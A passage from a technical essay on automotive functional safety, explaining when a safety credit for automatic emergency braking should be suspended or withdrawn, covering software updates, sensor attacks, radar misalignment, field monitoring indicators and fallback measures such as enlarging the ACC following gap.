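A software update alone can remove AEB's independence from the camera. For example, it might make AEB wait for the camera's confirmation to reduce false braking, and it could reach the whole fleet within days. The York guidance requires a new failure analysis when engineers change a design to fix a hazard, and the same condition should apply to a credit. If the manufacturer changes the sensor, the trigger, the priority rule or the brake path, it should suspend the AEB credit until the bench test and the affected track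 runs have been repeated. Retraining the camera network also affects the driver's entry if it changes the warning or how the car follows.

Other reasons come from outside the design. A researcher may publish an attack in which one object deceives the camera and radar together. Repair shops may leave radars out of alignment. A new hands-off function may change what drivers do while they supervise.

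Field data can reveal some of this. Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* describes continuously monitoring safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions behind a safety argument still hold. Useful indicators here would be how often the camera and radar disagree, how often AEB brakes without cause, and how often AEB is off. If drivers switch AEB off on more than one drive in ten, it can no longer be credited as protection.

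Withdrawing a credit restores the requirement it had relaxed. If the credit had lowered the camera module's ASIL, the manufacturer cannot raise it again by updating cars already on the road. It may have to switch the function off until it adds another layer of protection. A less drastic measure is to make ACC keep a reported gap of 67.5 metres, so that the true gap is still the intended 45 metres if the camera overestimates it by 50%.
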